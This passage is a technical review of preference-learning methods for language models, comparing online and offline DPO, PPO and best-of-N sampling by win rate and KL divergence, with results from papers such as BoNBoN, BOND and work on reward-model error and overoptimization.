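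Swamy and colleagues also found evidence against several simpler explanations. Online DPO barely improved when they nearly tripled its training data by adding more prompts, so the number of fresh samples was probably not the cause. They favor an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and training has to consider only policies that do well by such a rule. DPO has to learn how to write good answers directly from the pairs, which takes more data.

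This study uses best-of-N to evaluate reward models. Best-of-N produced better summaries with a standard reward model than with the reward implied by a DPO policy. With a reward model much smaller than the policy, the summaries were about as good as with one the same size as the policy. Both results are consistent with the idea that judging summaries is comparatively easy.

If the account is right, the gap should also close when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, where there is little to plan, online training added about one percentage point at most. With a reward that counted word overlap with a particular human summary, it added nothing. The overlap test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reward model without access to the human summary will predict the overlap poorly, and nobody expects a poor reward model to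 help. The experiments used small models and a single summarization dataset, and they compared two forms of DPO, so it is still uncertain how much of PPO's lead the account explains.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that a reward model doesn't always help. RLHF does better when the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy can't represent the ideal behavior. DPO does better when the policy can represent the ideal behavior but the reward model can't represent people's preferences.

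In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that win rate is the only kind of evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and how often a model gives each answer. Apart from its KL penalty, RLHF optimizes a form of win rate, but DPO does not. They show that DPO's loss can improve while the win rate falls, even if the training answers always come from the current model. They therefore recommend using win rate rather than loss to decide when to stop DPO training.

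In theory, RLHF should beat DPO. In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, however, RLHF fell well short of its theoretical win rate, apparently because PPO had difficulty optimizing the objective. On the Anthropic data, PPO's win rates over the starting model at four successively weaker KL penalties were 54.6%, 69.4%, 63.9% and 70.5%, whereas theory predicts a steady rise. PPO did worse when its reward came from the model that judged the results instead of a learned reward model. A run's training loss predicted its win rate better than the strength of the KL penalty or the quality of the reward did.

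These results give a reason to doubt that best-of-N and PPO perform alike. With the judge's own preferences as the reward, five of the eight PPO runs across two datasets ended with a win rate below 50% against the model they started from. If best-of-N ranked answers by how often the judge would prefer them to the starting model's answers, its expected win rate would be at least 50% for any N. Zhang and Ranganath did not include best-of-N in their main experiments, and Swamy and colleagues used it only to compare reward models.

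## Win rate and reward at a given distance from the starting model

The result of a comparison can depend on how strongly researchers optimize with each method. More PPO training or a larger N raises the reward model's score, but also moves the answers further from the reference policy. A PPO model might therefore beat best-of-16 only because it moved further, so researchers run each method at several strengths and plot reward or win rate against KL divergence from the reference policy. The method with the higher curve, or frontier, improves more at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N usually does very well on these plots, partly for mathematical reasons, but the plots aren't always an equal comparison.

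### How PPO and best-of-N use KL divergence

Gao and colleagues ran enough experiments to fit a formula to each method's curve. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

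$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The first constant in each formula measures the gain from moving away from the reference policy, and the second measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. PPO's curve rises and falls over a longer distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

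Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO peaked at a higher gold reward. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimized.

KL divergence counts every change to the distribution, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose the reference policy starts half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the choice doesn't affect quality. A model that learns always to write "Sure" has moved 0.69 nats from the reference without improving its answers, which is more than the 0.64 nats of best-of-4. Small shifts also add up, since 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Best-of-N avoids changes unrelated to reward because it adjusts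 an answer's probability only according to its reward rank.

The PPO runs used mostly default settings and no KL penalty. In a separate test, adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to the settings.

### Frontiers for PPO, DPO and IPO

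*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-N with PPO, DPO and IPO, a method related to DPO that uses different regularization. The main experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. DPO and IPO used fresh pairs of answers from the current model, scored with the reward, which made the comparison fairer to them than training on a fixed dataset would have.

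| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies in Reddit conversations | Average length | Best-of-N ahead of PPO, DPO and IPO |
| Helpful and harmless replies | Win rate over the starting model, judged by PaLM 2-L | Best-of-N ahead of PPO and IPO |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Win rate over the starting model, judged by PaLM 2-L | Best-of-N ahead of IPO |

In the first task, length was both the reward and the final measure, so errors in a reward model can't explain the ranking. The plots may understate best-of-N's lead because they use a formula that gives an upper bound on its KL. Mudgal and colleagues also cite the DPO paper as evidence that best-of-N has a better frontier than PPO, but that paper plots a KL frontier only for the sentiment task and includes no best-of-N runs in it.

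These plots don't show how much computation sampling takes. To reduce it, Mudgal and colleagues trained a scorer to predict the final reward of an unfinished answer. Their method samples K continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the length task, K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. In the other two tasks, the method did better than IPO but worse than best-of-N.

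The method also worked well when applied to a DPO model. At about 5 nats from the original model, sampling eight continuations at a time from the DPO model gave roughly the same win rate as sampling 32 at a time from the original. Training and sampling can therefore complement each other, although combining PPO with best-of-N added little in WebGPT.

### Why best-of-N is hard to beat on win rate

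*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate a policy can reach at each KL divergence from the reference policy. With the reward model as judge, the win rate is the average of $u$, the quantile of a response's reward among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The problem therefore has the same form as PPO's objective, with $u$ in place of the reward. The solution multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ sets the KL divergence. Best-of-N uses a factor proportional to $u^{N-1}$ instead.

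Best-of-N sampling comes close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 67.6%, and best-of-2 itself reaches 66.7%. For best-of-4, the figures are 80.4% and 80%. Gui and colleagues show that the gap is always below one percentage point and shrinks as N grows.

If ties are negligible, even a perfectly tuned PPO or DPO model can't rise noticeably above best-of-N on this plot. A model far below the curve was optimized poorly, was trained for something other than win rate, or changed its answers in ways that don't affect their rank. This makes best-of-N a useful reference curve for trained models. But the proof assumes that the same scores are used to pick and judge the answers, so it doesn't establish this limit when people judge them.

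*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N exactly solves the KL-regularized problem for a different reward, $\log u$, with penalty coefficient $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. Substituting these into the general solution gives the factor $e^{(N-1)\log u} = u^{N-1}$. Choosing N is therefore equivalent to choosing $\beta$, which is 1 for best-of-2 and $1/15$ for best-of-16.

The logarithm puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd increases it as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-N less likely than standard RLHF to exploit flaws in the reward model.

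### When the size of the reward matters

PPO usually maximizes expected reward, which depends on how much better one answer is than another as well as on their order. The best policy for this objective is the exponential tilt from the derivation of DPO, which weights the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$.

| Quantity to maximize at a given KL divergence | Optimal factor | How close best-of-N comes |
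|---|---|---|
| Average log quantile | $u^{N-1}$ | Exactly optimal |
| Win rate over the reference policy | $e^{cu}$ | Within one percentage point |
| Expected reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Depends on how the rewards are spread |

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the exponential tilt as answers get longer, meaning that the KL divergence per token between them goes to zero. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Neither is true of real language models. N also has to grow exponentially with length. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token from the starting model, a 500-token answer needs an N of about 150, but at 0.1 nats it needs more than 10²¹.

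Their simulations suggest that the match can be close even without these conditions. With random distributions over more than 1,000 possible answers, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimal tilt stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which best-of-N does poorly. A model has three possible answers with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.24 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, but the optimal tilt reaches 0.32 at the same divergence. Much of best-of-4's KL divergence comes from raising the middle answer from 20% to 50%, although that answer has a low reward. The optimal tilt leaves it at about 19% and raises the best answer from 5% to 34%.

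Soft best-of-n closes this gap by picking one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. It approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ shrinks and the reference policy as $\lambda$ grows. For a fixed $\lambda$, its KL divergence from the optimal tilt shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Ordinary best-of-n therefore has close to the highest possible win rate at a given distance from the starting model, but a trained model could clearly beat it on expected reward if a few rare answers are far better than the rest.

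### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

If best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate, a model that learned to imitate it would get the same benefit from a single sample. AlpacaFarm fine-tuned the model on the winning answers but captured little of the gain. Gui and colleagues also saw only a marginal improvement from this approach, so they also trained on the losing answers.

BoNBoN draws eight answers to each prompt from Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on preferred answers, and trains the model on the best and worst of the eight. One part of the loss raises the probability of the best answer. The other part sets a target for how much training should increase the log of the ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst's. By the best-of-N formula, this target is $(N-1)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}\right)$, or about 18 nats for N = 8. Used alone, the second part can lower the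 probability of both answers and shift it to others, often very long ones. The first part prevents this.

On the Anthropic dialogues, the BoNBoN model won about 85% of comparisons with its starting model, while the formula gives 89% for best-of-8. It therefore kept most of the gain while generating only one sample. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only with much larger changes, in some cases nearly doubling the average answer length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these length differences well, which is another reason to be careful with comparisons at equal KL divergence.

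BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues, trains a model to match the whole best-of-N distribution. To avoid drawing many samples, it repeatedly imitates best-of-2, each time starting from an improved model. Picking the better of two best-of-2 answers is the same as best-of-4, and another round gives best-of-8. In summarization tests with T5, a small Google model, repeatedly imitating best-of-2 gave essentially the same trade-off between quantile and KL divergence as imitating best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 directly.

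On Gemma 7B, a larger Google model, BOND, which trains a model to imitate best-of-N sampling, earned more reward than REINFORCE at a given KL divergence. This held at all four penalty strengths tested. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Google also used BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models. But the main Gemma experiments did not include best-of-N itself, so they don't show how much of the benefit of best-of-N the trained model kept.

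### When the reward model makes mistakes

The optimality results above assume that the reward model's scores are correct. Two later papers allow for errors in those scores and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the expected true reward. They compare best-of-N with a good target policy and measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on the reference policy's answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N's shortfall is at most on the order of

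$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $C$ measures how much more likely the target policy's answers are under that policy than under the reference policy. As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model scores far too high. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible algorithm achieves $\varepsilon$. Ignoring the other factors, an error of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible algorithm.

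Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the better rate. It accepts or rejects sampled answers based on their scores, but limits how strongly it can favor any one answer. On grade-school math problems, its accuracy held up as N increased, while best-of-N's eventually fell.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often a better measure than reward, because reward models learn from comparisons and the true reward may have no meaningful scale. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two of the reference policy's answers in the wrong order. When error is measured this way, no method that samples from the reference policy and scores the answers can improve on well-tuned best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor.

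| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Expected true reward | Win rate |
| Reward model's error | Squared error of its scores | Share of pairs it misorders |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with too large an N | Gets worse | Gets worse |

The results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on rare answers with extreme rewards, which can change the expected reward a great deal but have little effect on the win rate. The two papers agree that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal when every answer is simply right or wrong, since expected reward and win rate are then equivalent. Huang and colleagues also find it optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when no answer is vastly more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy.

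An example shows why a large N does harm in both settings. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of them. The true win rate of best-of-N then peaks at about 82% near N = 10 and falls to 52% at N = 64. At N = 128, the chance of drawing at least one bad answer is 72%, and the win rate is 28%. If those answers are dangerous as well as poor, the expected reward falls further, but the win rate stays the same.

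Sriraman and Block propose a simpler fix than InferenceTimePessimism, which is to draw N answers and pick one at random from the top $N/M$. M sets how selective the method is, so increasing N no longer does harm. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common, since M needs tuning too. They note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism or needed fewer samples.

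Sriraman and Block's assumptions fit comparisons with PPO and DPO more closely, because those comparisons usually report win rates. However, their proof covers only methods that sample from the reference policy and score the answers, so it doesn't show that best-of-N beats a trained model.

Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy on more preference comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization with both best-of-N and PPO. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.
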